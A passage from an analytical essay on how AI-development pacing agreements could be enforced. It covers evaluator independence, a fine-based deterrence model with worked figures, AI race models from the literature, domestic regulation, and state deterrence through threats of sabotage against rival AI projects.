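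There are also doubts about the evaluators' independence and capacity. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but Tom's Guide points out that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Anthropic's own proposal for a law, described by The Decoder, is stricter. It would require at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for assigning evaluators so that companies cannot choose the most lenient. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people cannot audit a developer of that size, and compared them with the teams of examiners that large banks receive.

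### A fine against a lead

The condition for a single chance to cheat was (p − a)D ≥ G. It assumed that the threatener could always punish once it had the evidence, which may not be true of a developer. By then it may have become so important to the country's defence that the government will not touch it, or its lead may have made it rich enough to ignore the fine. Let s be the chance that punishment is still possible once someone has found the breach. A cheat then expects to lose psD. A developer that complies still expects to lose aD, because it has gained no lead that might protect it from a mistaken punishment. So the condition becomes

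(ps − a)D ≥ G.

A 3% fine on a developer with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion. If p is 0.3, a is 0.05 and punishment is always still possible (s = 1), the fine offsets a gain of only (0.3 − 0.05) × $1.5 billion, or $0.375 billion. Even this small penalty is hypothetical, because the 3% is borrowed from the AI Act.

The gain could be far larger than that. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion soon after it listed its shares. If a forbidden lead raised such a company's value by 1%, the gain would be about $13 billion. The table keeps the same values of p and a.

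| Chance that punishment is still possible (s) | Gain that a $1.5 billion fine offsets | Fine needed to offset a gain of $13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $375 million | $52 billion |
| 0.5 | $150 million | $130 billion |
| 0.2 | $15 million | $1,300 billion |

If s is 0.2, the fine must equal the value of the whole company. If s falls to one sixth, a cheat is no more likely to be punished than an honest developer, and no fine is large enough. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good estimates of them. But s depends heavily on how soon the breach is discovered. If evaluators needed four months to discover that a developer had ignored a fourteen-day wait, the developer could already have used the forbidden research in its next model.

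A regulator could instead delay the cheat's next model. If cheating gains a developer three months and s is 1, a twelve-month delay is just enough to deter it, because 0.25 × 12 is 3. An honest developer would expect to lose about 18 days to mistaken delays. The delay takes away the cheat's lead and benefits its rivals, so they would have no reason to ask the regulator for leniency. The regulator would still need to impose the delay before the cheat had made its lead permanent, and no American law clearly gave a regulator the power to do so.

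### What race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down but make its AI less likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The model also includes *enmity*, or how much a team minds losing to another. When enmity is 1, a team regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

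Suppose taking every precaution sets a team back by one unit, and two teams both know that one leads by 0.2. In equilibrium, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by enmity, up to the maximum. If enmity is 1, the leader takes a fifth of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.4, it takes half, and the chance falls to 50%. If it took more, the other team would cut its own precautions and overtake it. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that teams can become more reckless when they know more about one another's capabilities. An evaluator who reveals how close a rival is could therefore make the race more dangerous. Reporting only whether a company is complying would mostly avoid this.

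Their model contains no sanctions. Adding a fine would probably change little, because they assume the first powerful AI would be so decisive that s would be close to zero. A regulator would have to step in before anyone won.

Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, model pairs of developers who repeatedly choose whether to take precautions. Skipping them is faster but risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well. If skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed and the final prize is far larger than the other payoffs, developers as a group are better off being careful once the risk of disaster exceeds 50%, but they tend to keep skipping precautions until it reaches about 83%. Between these two figures, sanctions could make the group better off. Below 50%, they would only slow down work that benefits the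 group. These thresholds count only developers' gains and losses, however, and the public might not agree that a 40% risk of disaster is worth taking.

The same researchers added sanctions in later work. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments Through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), a careful developer can give up some of its own speed to slow down a careless rival. This sometimes makes developers more careful, but it can also hold back harmless work. In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), developers can choose whether to make a binding pledge, and only those that break one are punished. In short races, this worked better than punishing everyone who took risks. The result is encouraging for pacing agreements, but it depends on sanctions reaching the right company in time, and the model leaves out antitrust law.

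### Are developers easier to bind than states?

AI developers are easier to hold to an agreement than states in one important way, because a government stands above them. It can search a company's offices, seize its records and jail executives who lie to investigators, none of which it could do to another state without a war. Punishing a company also does the government relatively little harm, so the threat is easier to believe. A developer can also have more assurance that it won't be punished if it complies, because it can appeal a wrongful fine in court, while Saddam Hussein had no court to appeal to. Developers also have employees who may disapprove of cheating, and some states protect employees who report it.

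The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation, before an international agreement. In a passage quoted by a reader, the AI Futures Project claims that the US government could already require American developers to pace their work, and could set this up quickly. Nuclear operators and their regulator are a good precedent.

But the government has to want to punish a breach. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the September accord as "self-policing". The federal task force he announced on 4 October had 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Clubic reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, dismissed the developers' request for an antitrust exemption as a pretext for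 building a cartel. An American regulator also has little power over Chinese developers, and politicians may not want to hold back their own companies while foreign ones continue.

Developers are also harder to bind than governments. They may have to ask whether their agreement is legal, while governments signing a ceasefire do not. A few researchers with access to a new model could break a waiting period in an afternoon, whereas an invasion takes an army. Competition between developers also moves quickly, so a company that broke the agreement might not lose a lawsuit until years after the lead it gained had stopped mattering.

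The argument that developers are easier to bind seems stronger, but it is mostly an argument for regulation. Without a law on the pace of AI development, the developers' government was more likely in December 2026 to challenge a pacing agreement than to enforce it.

### States that threaten each other's AI projects

No higher authority can punish governments, so some strategists have suggested that governments could threaten each other with force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it thought the project might give the rival lasting dominance. The state might start with cyberattacks on training runs and could go as far as bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think that states can strengthen it by making clear which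 projects would provoke an attack.

This standing threat has no agreement behind it, and it depends on intelligence about what rivals are doing. Arnold (2025) replied in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the strategy assumes. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show whether the computers inside are designing drugs or a more capable AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and defended deterrence as better than the alternatives.

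Even if the alternatives to an attack are poor, a government acting on bad intelligence could attack a rival that was holding back, as in Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war. Bombing also might not help if researchers have already copied the AI model elsewhere. The threatened state could offer inspections to prove its restraint, but, like Iraq, it would then have to open its most sensitive sites to a likely attacker.
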